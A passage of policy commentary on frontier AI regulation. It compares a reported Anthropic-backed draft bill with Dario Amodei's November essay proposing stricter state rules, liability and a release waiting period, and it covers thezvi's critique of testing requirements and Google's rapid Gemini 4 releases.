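A leaked draft bill has made some critics doubt that Anthropic wants what Amodei describes. According to Tech Trenches, Politico reported on 16 October that the company had been promoting the bill in Congress. Under the draft, only the Department of Commerce could have tried to halt a model, and the department would have had to persuade a federal judge of an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The draft would also have overridden state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reports. Two days later, an Anthropic policy lead said that the company would revise the language on state laws.

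The November essay goes much further. Its proposals would let states add stricter rules in most areas, keep developers liable for harm caused by carelessness even if they had followed the regulations, and let regulators stop internal training as well as releases. Anthropic may have changed its mind in six weeks, or the essay may describe Amodei's ideal and the draft may contain what the company thought Congress might pass. The essay does not name a bill or a sponsor for the waiting period. A new draft that included the waiting period would be better evidence of what Anthropic is prepared to support.

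In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2 December), thezvi supports Amodei's positions on state laws and liability but doubts that his requirements for assessments and tests would have "teeth". The large developers already test their models, so a duty to test changes little unless someone can act on a bad result. He asks who would audit the risk assessments and decide whether they were good enough, and suspects that a developer could meet almost any written requirement without revealing much. Amodei does propose a power to block models, which partly answers this objection, but without published thresholds it is hard to predict when a regulator would use that power.

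Google has shown no sign of slowing down. Freedom Bunker counts four frontier models in Google's Gemini 4 series between mid-October and 18 November. Amodei described Anthropic's six-week delay as very substantial, because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A developer with a three-month lead would lose about half of it in a six-week delay. A wait of 60 to 90 days that applied only to that developer could erase most or all of the rest.
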